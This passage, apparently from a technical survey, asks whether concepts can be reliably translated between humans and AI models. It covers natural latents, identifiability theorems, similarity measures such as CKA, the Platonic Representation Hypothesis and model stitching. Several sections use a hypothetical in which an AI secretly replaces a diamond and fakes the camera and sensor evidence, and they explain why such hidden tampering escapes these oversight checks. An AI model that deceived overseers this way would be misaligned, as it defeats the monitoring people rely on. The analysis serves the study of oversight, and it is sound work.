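The first term on the right is the mediation error, the dependence between X and Y that Bob's latent doesn't explain. The other two are Alice's redundancy errors. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof. We can split our uncertainty about Λ given M into the part that learning X would remove and the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most H(Λ | X). The part that X would remove is at most I(X; Y | M) + H(Λ | Y), because X can reduce our uncertainty only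 by giving information about Y, or information about Λ that Y doesn't give.

For example, suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and considers every bias equally likely. Her latent is the majority result of the first batch. The second batch almost always has the same majority, so it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about her latent, most of it from nearly fair coins. The coin's bias is an exact mediator between the batches, so it must determine Carol's majority result to within 0.058 bits.

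The theorem doesn't rule out Quine's proxies, because replacing every value of a natural latent with a stand-in still gives a natural latent. It does settle which situations Bob's model has to distinguish, and an overseer seldom needs more than that. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that data can identify a structure of relations but not a unique set of underlying variables. On this view, a representation is good enough if it supports every distinction that an analyst can bring about by manipulating the system. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always appear together, so no manipulation would separate them.

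The guarantee is also only that a translation exists. The function from M to Λ could be so complicated that nobody would ever find it, and Bob's model might not use the information in a form that an overseer could steer. A natural latent is sure to pass the test of prediction, but not the tests of use or truth.

### Exact and failed translation in two small cases

Let S be a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. X consists of S and a private random bit, and Y consists of S and a different private random bit. If Alice's latent is S, it is a mediator because S is all that X and Y have in common, and it is redundant because it appears in both. If Bob's latent is the whole of X, it contains S and some irrelevant noise, and the translation is exact.

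Alice could also have used the whole of X, which is a mediator but not redundant. If Bob used the whole of Y, his latent would contain S but nothing about the private bit in X, so only the S half of Alice's concept would translate.

Now suppose that X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of it that comes out wrong 10% of the time. Alice again uses X as her latent. It is still a mediator, but its redundancy error with respect to Y is:

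H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

If Bob uses Y, the best translation of his latent into Alice's is wrong one time in ten and lacks nearly half of the one bit of information in Alice's latent.

Alice cannot avoid this by choosing a better latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, from June 2026, connects the problem to two ideas from the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information someone could extract with certainty from either observation alone. Here there is none, because all four combinations of X and Y are possible, so a function of X and a function of Y can always agree only if both are constant. Aaron Wyner asked for the simplest mediator, which here is a hidden fair bit that X and Y each copy with an error rate of about 5.3%. It carries 0.873 bits of information about the pair, although X and Y share only 0.531 bits. Using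 this bit would reduce Alice's redundancy error, but either observation alone would still leave about 0.298 bits of uncertainty about it.

An exact natural latent exists only if the extractable information, the mutual information and the information in Wyner's mediator are all equal. Even a little noise can prevent this. Suppose that X is a random bit and Y is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time Y is an independent random bit instead. The noise reduces the mutual information only from 1 bit to 0.955, but it reduces the extractable information from 1 bit to 0.

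### When two agents almost agree

The theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob must still agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* presents a counterexample to the hope that near agreement would be enough. Someone sends a random message X of one million bits through a channel, and Y is what comes out. If the channel works, Y is identical to X. If it is broken, Y is a million unrelated random bits. Let P₀ be the distribution of X and Y for a working channel and Q₀ the distribution for a broken one. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, which is less than one in a quadrillion:

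P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀ (Alice)

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀ (Bob)

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the average evidence, in bits, that an observation drawn from P gives for P over Q. Here it is about 50 bits in both directions, which is small compared with a million-bit message. But Alice's natural latent is the message itself, while Bob has no connection to explain, so he can use a constant latent. Each latent has errors of only about a billionth of a bit under its owner's probabilities, but the two differ by a million bits of information, so Alice's latent cannot be translated into Bob's.

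Commenters on the post questioned whether this is a defect. A short experimental result can rightly persuade a scientist to replace one theory of the brain with another that uses different concepts, so we should expect a little evidence to separate some ontologies. Alice and Bob can also settle their dispute by experiment. If the first 100 bits of a message arrive unchanged, Bob has 100 bits of evidence that the channel works, which outweighs the initial 50 bits against it. An overseer is in a worse position if nobody has run the decisive experiment, or if running it would be dangerous.

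Another reply is that the agents should construct their latents in a particular way. Each agent draws a new value X′ from their own probabilities for X given Y, and a new value Y′ from their probabilities for Y given X. The pair (X′, Y′) is the latent. Alice's pair almost always contains the message, while Bob's is almost always noise, so they still disagree about which values are likely. However, they agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the message. If there are n observations, and Z stands for all of them and Z′ for the resampled values, the general bound is:

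average of D(P(Z′ | Z) ‖ Q(Z′ | Z)) ≤ n · D(P‖Q)

The average is over observations drawn from Alice's distribution. With two observations and a divergence of 50 bits, the bound is 100 bits. The bound is weak when there are many observations, and it helps only if both agents build their concepts by resampling.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* uses a fixed set of data instead of probability distributions over the observations, and measures the information in a latent by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If both agents' latents meet versions of the two conditions, a short program can compute each latent from the other. This approach doesn't have the problem with tiny mixtures, but the agents must have seen the same data, and no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

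### The price of an approximate concept

Agents who agree perfectly about the probabilities still have to deal with noise. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from July 2026, calculates the smallest errors any latent can have when X and Y follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with a positive correlation ρ. For example, X and Y might be the readings of two imperfect thermometers in the same room.

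The calculation uses a slightly different redundancy error, which is the information about Λ that one observation adds once we know the other. Write r₁ = I(Λ; Y | X) and r₂ = I(Λ; X | Y), and let δ = I(X; Y | Λ) be the mediation error. For any latent and any distribution, Gaussian or not:

r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X, Y) − I(X; Y) + δ

This follows from two identities. The information X and Y together give about Λ is the information Y gives plus what X adds once Y is known, so I(Λ; X, Y) = I(Λ; Y) + r₂. The information Λ and X together give about Y is the same whichever of the two is counted first, so I(X; Y) + r₁ = I(Λ; Y) + δ. Solving for r₁ and r₂ and adding them cancels I(Λ; Y), which leaves r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X, Y) − I(X; Y) + δ. Therefore, if part of a concept can't be read from one observation, the concept carries more information about the observations than they share, or it leaves some of their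 agreement unexplained.

For a given δ, the best latent is therefore the one that carries the least information about X and Y. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, had already found this minimum:

I(Λ; X, Y) = ½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)(1 − α) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + α))], where α = √(1 − 2^(−2δ))

Here α is the correlation that remains between X and Y once we know Λ. We can substitute this into the sum above, along with I(X; Y) = ½ log₂ [1/(1 − ρ²)] and δ = ½ log₂ [1/(1 − α²)]. Most of the factors cancel. Dividing the total equally between the two observations gives the smallest possible redundancy error for each:

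r = ½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)/(1 + α)]

With a correlation of 0.8, the observations share 0.737 bits, and the formula gives:

| Mediation error δ (bits) | Smallest redundancy error r (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.05 | 0.258 |
| 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.737 | 0 |

In the last row, the latent is a constant that explains none of the agreement. The third row balances the errors best, and no latent can have all of them below 0.159 bits. The redundancy error falls fastest at first, dropping by about 40% when 7% of the agreement is left unexplained.

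If we require a perfect mediator, the redundancy error is ½ log₂(1 + ρ). It rises towards half a bit as the observations become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. The error is also half a bit if Alice and Bob each roll a weighted die many times. Combining their rolls doubles the data behind Alice's estimate of the weighting and halves its variance, which reduces her uncertainty by half a bit however many rolls she already had.

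Half a bit is a modest loss for a quantity like temperature. Halving the variance reduces the typical error by a factor of only about 1.4, and two accurate thermometers can share many times more than half a bit of information. The loss matters more when an important decision depends on a sharp threshold, because two agents with almost the same estimate can still disagree about whether the quantity has crossed it.

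Real concepts usually involve several features. Sula and Gastpar's solution for this case sets a single limit on the correlation left unexplained in each feature. Suppose that two photographs agree about an object's shape with a correlation of 0.9 and about its texture with a correlation of 0.3. If the limit is 0.5, the best latent explains enough about the shape to reduce the remaining correlation to 0.5, and it leaves out texture, which is already below the limit. The series' *Introduction* predicts that concepts shared by increasingly distant observers will lose features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. It also acknowledges that the world is not even approximately Gaussian. The sum rule holds for any distribution, but the exact numbers in the table assume a Gaussian one.

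The latents in these calculations may contain randomness of their own, but Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee needs a latent that the observations determine. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argued that whenever a random latent has small errors, a latent determined by the observations exists with comparably small errors. A step in the proof was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

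### Could an overseer rely on natural latents?

An overseer could use the theorem to check a candidate translation without any labelled answers. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a researcher who finds certain directions in a network that has been given two sets of die rolls. If the activations along those directions mediate between the two sets, and can be estimated well from either set alone, they carry approximately the same information as what Alice calls the die's bias. The researcher doesn't need to ask the network anything, so a human simulator isn't a concern.

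This works less well for the diamond in the vault. Let X be the video and Y the list of commands sent to the machinery. If the commands replace the diamond and fake the video, the AI can infer the theft from Y but not from X, so "the diamond is in the vault" is not redundant across these two observations. The overseer would need two observations that each reveal a theft, such as the video and the weight on the pedestal, but a careful thief would tamper with both. The guarantee is stronger for things that leave traces in more places, so it is weakest for things that someone is trying to hide.

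The small errors that the theorem allows can also include a serious failure. If a hidden theft has a probability of 0.0001, as in the earlier version of the vault example, a translation that never reported one would leave an average uncertainty of only about 0.0015 bits, far less than in Carol's coin example. Entropy is an average over what the agents expect to happen, so a rare event contributes little to it even if the overseer cares about that event most.

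The other assumptions are also hard to meet. We often use an AI because it predicts better than we do, which means we disagree with it about the observations. But the theorem requires agreement only about X and Y, so the overseer can choose a pair that both sides predict equally well. To find a human concept among the AI's variables, the overseer takes Alice's place and the AI takes Bob's. The AI's variables must then explain all of the connection between X and Y. A network may spread that explanation across many layers, so a researcher who examines only one could miss part of the mediator.

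### Networks with the same outputs

Neural networks have a definite structure, which makes other guarantees possible. Research on identifiability asks how much of a model's internal structure we could work out from its outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answered this for a large family of models that includes standard language models. Such a model turns a text x into a list of numbers u(x) at its last layer, and it has another list v(y) for each possible next word y. It multiplies the matching entries and adds them up to give each word a score, and the word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. For any two words y and z:

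ln [P(y | x) / P(z | x)] = u(x) · (v(y) − v(z))

Suppose two models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and u(x) has d entries in each model. The left side of the equation is then the same for both. If we write the equation for d suitable pairs of words, we can solve for one model's u(x), which equals a fixed matrix times the other model's u(x). For example, if d = 1, the first model might have u = 1 and a difference of 2 between its word values, while the second has u = 4 and a difference of 0.5. Both products are 2, so the models give the same probabilities, and we translate from the first model to the second by multiplying u by 4.

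A linear map can therefore translate perfectly between the last layers of the two models. The words must be varied enough for the d equations to have a single solution, which is a reasonable assumption for a language model with a large vocabulary. The assumption that separately trained models give identical probabilities for every text is much less realistic. The theorem also covers only the last layer, while overseers often place probes in the middle of a network.

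*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that nearly identical outputs are not enough to guarantee a faithful translation, because the divergence between two models gives little weight to unlikely answers, while the internal representation depends on the ratios between all the probabilities. Suppose one model classifies a picture of a cat as "cat" with probability 99.99%, "dog" with 0.009% and "truck" with 0.001%, and a second model swaps the figures for "dog" and "truck". The divergence is only about 0.00025 bits. But the natural logarithm of the ratio between "dog" and "truck" is 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second, so their representations of the picture must differ. If such swaps affect some pictures and not others, there is generally no linear map between the two representations.

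Nielsen and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, could fit the data almost equally well and still have dissimilar representations. They also defined a stricter distance between output distributions and proved that models close by this distance have similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations. Developers usually compare models by average prediction error, which does not guarantee similar representations.

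### Hard tasks with few solutions

Networks might also have similar internal variables because their task has few solutions. According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve the same hard task are more likely to resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned this idea into theorems, mainly to explain why artificial networks resemble the brain. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map converts one into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from scale.

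Their first theorem states that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided that the task makes use of its units. The reason is that a nonlinear step comes between the layers. In a common version called ReLU, each unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that network A has two units, and that network B has the sum and the difference of A's units instead:

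| A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Before ReLU, a linear map translates perfectly between the networks. After ReLU, no linear map from A to B does. The first three rows leave only one candidate, and it turns (1, 1) into (0, 2) instead of the correct (2, 0). The networks stay linearly related both before and after ReLU only if their units match individually.

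A unit counts as used if its input crosses zero during the task and the next layer depends on its output. If every network of this design needs at least 800 used units to solve the task, and the layer has 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees a match for at least 80% of the layer. Harder tasks need more used units, so the guarantee covers a larger share of the layer.

A further theorem extends the match to the rest of the network. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and have no redundant units, then their earlier layers are strongly aligned, except for a set of parameter values so small that a random choice would have no chance of landing in it. Linear identifiability could supply the starting point for models with identical outputs. When the alignment at the last layer is only approximate, the proportion of matching units in a layer r with d units is at least:

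1 − e² · (product of L² over the layers between) / ((1 − θ)² d)

Here e is the error at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must match to count (1 would be perfect), and L limits how much the error can grow when we go back one layer. The bound weakens quickly as we go back through more layers. For example, if we go back ten layers with L = 2 in each, θ = 0.9 and d = 1,000, the bound guarantees nothing unless e is below about 0.003.

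In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, which researchers commonly use for probing and steering. Yamins and Nayebi find that weak alignment spreads back through the residual stream, but that the stream's individual numbers need not match between networks. The parts that must match are inside the layers, in the components that compute the additions. To move a direction from one transformer's residual stream to another's, an overseer would therefore still have to fit a linear map.

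Real networks are also not minimal. Engineers can often remove many of a trained network's weights with little effect on its performance, so a large model probably has units that the theorems don't constrain. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training might lead networks to the rare exceptions. An equally serious gap for oversight is that the theorems compare two solutions to the same task. A model that predicts text and a person who lives in the world have learned to solve different problems, so a concept that only one of them needs may have no counterpart in the other.

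## Do separately trained models form the same representations?

Theorems about idealized networks don't show how alike real models are, so researchers also compare trained models directly. Since the numbers in two models' activations don't match up one to one, researchers give both models the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. High scores on these comparisons led to a popular hypothesis that capable models are all converging on one representation of the world. But part of the apparent convergence was a side effect of the scoring methods, and models that contain the same information do not always use it.

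### Comparing tables of similarities

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brains, since nobody knows which neuron in one brain region, if any, corresponds to a given neuron in another region or to a unit in a computer model. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008, avoids the need to match them. For each system, we measure how far apart its responses to every pair of items are, and put the distances in a table. We then compare the tables:

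| Pair of items | Distance in system A | Distance in system B |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 20 |
| cat, car | 4 | 50 |
| dog, car | 5 | 60 |

The usual comparison is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. Here the correlation is 1, the highest possible value, even if system A has three neurons and system B has a thousand.

The most common measure for neural networks is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X have one row for each input and one column for each number in the first model's activations, with the average of each column subtracted. Let Y be the same for the second model. Then:

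CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The entries of YᵀX measure how strongly each number in one model's activations varies with each number in the other's. CKA is also equivalent to comparing two tables of similarities, as RSA does, where the similarity of two activations is their dot product. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance treats the activations as two clouds of points. It rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the geometry. For each input i, it finds the k closest inputs in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and calculates what fraction of them the models have in common:

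overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

### A perfect translation with a low score

None of these measures tells us directly whether a translation exists. Suppose that X has two uncorrelated axes with equal variance, scaled so that XᵀX has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Y is a copy of X with the first axis stretched tenfold. The diagonal of YᵀX is then 10 and 1, and that of YᵀY is 100 and 1, so:

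CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√(1² + 1²) · √(100² + 1²)) = 101 / 141.4 ≈ 0.71

A linear map can still translate perfectly by dividing Y's first number by ten. With 100 equal axes instead of two, stretching one tenfold would reduce CKA to about 0.20, but the translation would still be perfect.

CKA can also be high when one representation lacks a concept that the other has. Suppose the first axis of X has 100 times the variance of the second, and Y keeps only the first. CKA is 0.99995, but no map from Y can recover the second axis. If that axis distinguished real diamonds from fakes, an overseer who relied on the score would not notice the loss.

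Stretching can change an input's nearest neighbours too. If three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is closest to the first. Stretching the first axis tenfold moves the second input to (10, 0), so the third is now closest to the first.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts measures of similarity between representations by the differences they ignore. These include canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations correlate as strongly as possible.

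| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores equal scaling of all axes? | Ignores unequal stretching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | No | No |

According to Yao and colleagues, the claim that two models have the same representation is incomplete until we specify which differences to ignore. If we allow any linear map, the claim can become trivial, because a linear map can fit almost any two sets of activations perfectly when each activation has at least as many numbers as there are inputs. Models of different widths will almost never have the same representation if we require equal distances between activations.

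The choice also affects what an overseer can do with a map. In the stretched copy above, a steering direction of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), because it is added to the activations and must stretch with them. A probe with weights of (1, 1) instead becomes (0.1, 1), which cancels the stretch and keeps the reading the same.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph of a dog and a sentence about that dog both originate from the dog, so a model that gets good enough at handling either might have to represent the dog itself. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

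The main evidence came from 1,024 images, each paired with a text. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the texts to language models, and measured whether the two kinds of model placed the same items close together. More capable language models had representations more like those of the vision models, even though they were trained only on text.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis more formally: every kind of observation comes from the same underlying space through its own generating function, and learning recovers that space "up to some transform". This leaves open which transforms we should allow.

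Some critics accept that representations align but reject the explanation that models are converging on a probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a distribution is not a representation, so it is unclear what it would mean for representations to converge to it.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We can't tell from these correlations alone whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right. Finding the same state in a second brain wouldn't settle this. Landau and Keren favour theories on which the meaning of a state depends on what it does for the system, so we would have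 to study how later parts of the network use it. In the example of the diamond in the vault, two AIs could get a perfect similarity score even if both represented what the camera shows instead of where the diamond is.

### How size inflates the scores

The evidence also had a statistical problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated.

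One cause of high CKA scores between unrelated models is width, the number of entries in an activation. Wider models have more accidental correlations, and CKA squares the correlations, so positive and negative ones can't cancel out. If both models produce pure noise with d numbers for each of n inputs, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 with 256 numbers and 0.8 with 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations, which usually vary mostly along a few directions. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends much less on width. Its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

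The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to be higher than the highest of 20.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a method they call null calibration. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image goes with the wrong text, and recalculate the score. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, then:

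calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the researchers report the best pair of layers, they also take the best pair after each shuffle, using the same shuffle for every layer.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs of models. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the capability of the language model:

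| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The measures of overall geometry lost much of their relationship with capability, while the measures of neighbour agreement kept nearly all of theirs. The same pattern appeared with models trained on video. The models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other. This follows from the Platonic hypothesis, but could be true even if the Platonic hypothesis is false.

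### Structure, distances and fitted maps

Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap compares only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. To find out which of these differences matters, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a new measure that covers the whole dataset but also ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs.

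All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and overlap generally rose with model size. You et al. concluded that the models share global as well as local structure. The evidence for shared global structure is weaker than it sounds, because a minimum spanning tree always links every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may help explain why the new measure correlated at 0.968 with ordinary neighbour overlap.

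You and colleagues then gave each shared link less credit if the models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are a and b, after scaling each model's distances to a common range, the credit is:

exp(−|ln a − ln b| / t)

A smaller t is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, a link gets 91% of full credit when t = 1, 39% when t = 0.1 and almost none when t = 0.01. Averaged over the pairs of models, the scores kept the following share of their original values:

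| Strictness t | Nearest neighbours | Spanning-tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable as the rule got stricter, so it is more informative that the advantage of larger models also shrank. But a setting of 0.01 requires agreement to within about 1%, and the models kept more than 80% of the score at the mildest setting, which suggests that they disagree only moderately about distances.

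A translator doesn't need two models to have the same geometry, as long as it can find a map between them. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, 2026) measured both how similar the geometries were and how well a linear map could align them. It compared representations of the same 16,384 astronomical objects as seen in two sky surveys, using models from five families. An object's ten nearest neighbours in one representation and its ten nearest in the other had, on average, only 0.22 objects in common. A linear map fitted on other objects raised this to 0.42, compared with 0.03 by chance. The improvement was greater for larger models in all five families, so ease of translation increased faster with model size than the similarity of the original geometries did.

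The fitted maps stretched some directions much more than others, often by factors of 6 or more relative to the average, so they resemble the worked example in which CKA fell to 0.71. The fitting may have caused some of this unevenness, because ridge regression shrinks directions that it can't predict. In the median case, about 5% of the directions accounted for 90% of the improvement. Even the best maps left most neighbours unmatched, and a map fitted the other way gained less from model size. The study mainly compared two sets of images rather than two separately trained models.

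### Do individual concepts recur?

We can learn little about any particular concept from a single score for a whole layer. To look for individual concepts, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Many of these features respond to something recognizable, such as words for emotions.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features across pairs of related language models. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, pairs whose most strongly activating words didn't overlap, and features that matched more than one partner. They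 then tested whether the remaining features had the same arrangement in both models.

A version of CCA gave a score of 0.70 for middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave a lower score of 0.195, still far above the random score of 0.0004. We would expect this gap if the features correspond but the distances between them don't, since CCA is more tolerant of stretching.

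Groups of related features often matched well. In two small models from the Pythia family, features for emotions scored 0.83 and features for countries 0.72, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled pairs. In two Gemma models, the match for countries was not statistically significant. The filtering typically kept only about 20% of the pairs, so these results describe just the features with good partners. The models in each pair also came from the same family and split text into words in the same way.

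*SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single list of features shared by four language models. Of 90 features the researchers checked, 88 matched the same concept in all four models and the other two matched partly. The researchers also tested whether features had the same effect in each model by adding them to the models' activations and recording which words became more likely. This goes beyond Lan and colleagues' test because it covers what features do as well as when they are active. But a method designed to find shared features may miss those that only one model has.

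In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) searched for concepts in each model separately, without assuming that a concept is a direction. They grouped activations into dense clusters, which can be curved, and compared which words were grouped together in different models. The groupings matched closely between models of different sizes in Alibaba's Qwen family, but much less between Qwen and Meta's Llama. The method is limited because typically more than half of the words did not fall into any cluster.

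The same study found that Qwen models used some of the same clusters for an English sentence and its Mandarin translation. Llama did so less, and GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, hardly did so at all. Shared concepts therefore seem to depend on the models' training data as well as on the structure of the world.

How a model represents a concept also changes with context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and then in sentences about, for example, the feelings the word evokes. The resulting change in activation differed from word to word, and no single direction accounted for it. However, if two words' activations changed in similar ways in one model, they tended to do so in others.

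Hu and colleagues used this to make predictions without fitting a map. For example, they could predict how the activation for "friendship" would change in Llama by finding the words that moved most like it in Qwen and averaging those words' movements in Llama. The predictions were consistently better than those from shuffled data. Models whose pattern of movement was more similar to the strongest model's also tended to score higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.31 between model size and MMLU score.

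Most pairs of language models in this study scored above 0.7 through most of their layers on a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. This is compatible with the results of Gröger and colleagues, who tested whether the similarity between language models and vision models grows with capability. Two models trained on large amounts of text can have similar overall geometry even if a text model and an image model don't.

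### Comparisons with people

RSA can also compare a model with people. Researchers can ask people how similar each pair of items is, put the answers in a table and correlate this table with the model's. As Hu and colleagues note, Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can reproduce human-like conceptual structure when their prompts include a few examples.

Hu and colleagues used human ratings of how concrete words are. Across contexts of the same kind, the activations for concrete words moved in more uniform directions than those for abstract words, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation from the average direction. The models' representations therefore reflect the distinction people make between concrete and abstract words, but only moderately. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns to brain recordings, and argues that if brains share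 the Platonic representation, then whatever brings models closer to one another should also bring them closer to the brain.

A high correlation with human judgements would be encouraging, but could hide the disagreements that matter most to an overseer. Suppose a person and an AI judge 1,000 scenes and differ about only one, in which a thief has secretly replaced the diamond. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs of scenes, or 0.2%, include that scene, so the two tables would be almost identical.

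### Shared information that models may not use

Even when two models represent the same information, that information may not influence what they do. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it on another model. Across 14 models, the predictions were right 66% of the time.

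They then removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness, to see whether the models' answers would change. Only 1.5% of the answers changed. This test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so they repeated it with 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, and 5.5% of the answers changed.

Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but mostly don't use it. The evidence that they share it is thin, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The probe might also have detected how easy a problem was, which would help predict success even if the models didn't use it to work out the answer. The test could remove only information that the activations encode linearly.

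Their comparisons of whole layers are more striking, with CKA averaging 0.875 in the layers before the probe could first detect correctness and 0.274 in the layers after it. Models thus seem to encode a problem in similar ways but compute their answers differently, which fits the finding that joining two networks works better at early layers than at late ones. CKA was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve a mathematical problem correctly.

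Untrained models, which have random weights, were more alike (CKA 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Usama and Chang did not apply null calibration, and with 800 problems and thousands of numbers in many of the activations, chance alone could produce high CKA values. But nearest-neighbour overlap, which had a chance level below 0.01, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their common design and the wording of the inputs rather than from anything they have learned about the world.

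*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports a similar gap between two subjects within one model. It examines a direction that represents how authoritative a source is, which could affect whether a model relies on a text or its own memory. A direction found with facts about states distinguished the levels of authority almost perfectly with facts about countries, and vice versa. But using the direction from one set of facts to intervene on the other had almost no effect, at any layer, on whether the model relied on the text or its memory.

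## Can one network work with another network's internal states?

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, which similarity between their activations does not guarantee. It joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map. If the combined network still performs well, the late layers can work with states that a different network produced. But stitching can also succeed between networks that rely on entirely different information, so a translation can produce states that the receiving network can use without preserving what the original states meant.

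### How to stitch two networks

Suppose that two networks classify photographs. We freeze both, so that their weights can't change, and cut each in two at a chosen layer. One network, the sender, supplies the early layers, and the other, the receiver, supplies the late ones. A photograph goes through the sender's early layers, a map converts the resulting activation, and the receiver's late layers turn it into an answer. We train only the map, and then calculate:

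stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the receiver on its own

The map is usually linear, because a more powerful one might learn the task by itself.

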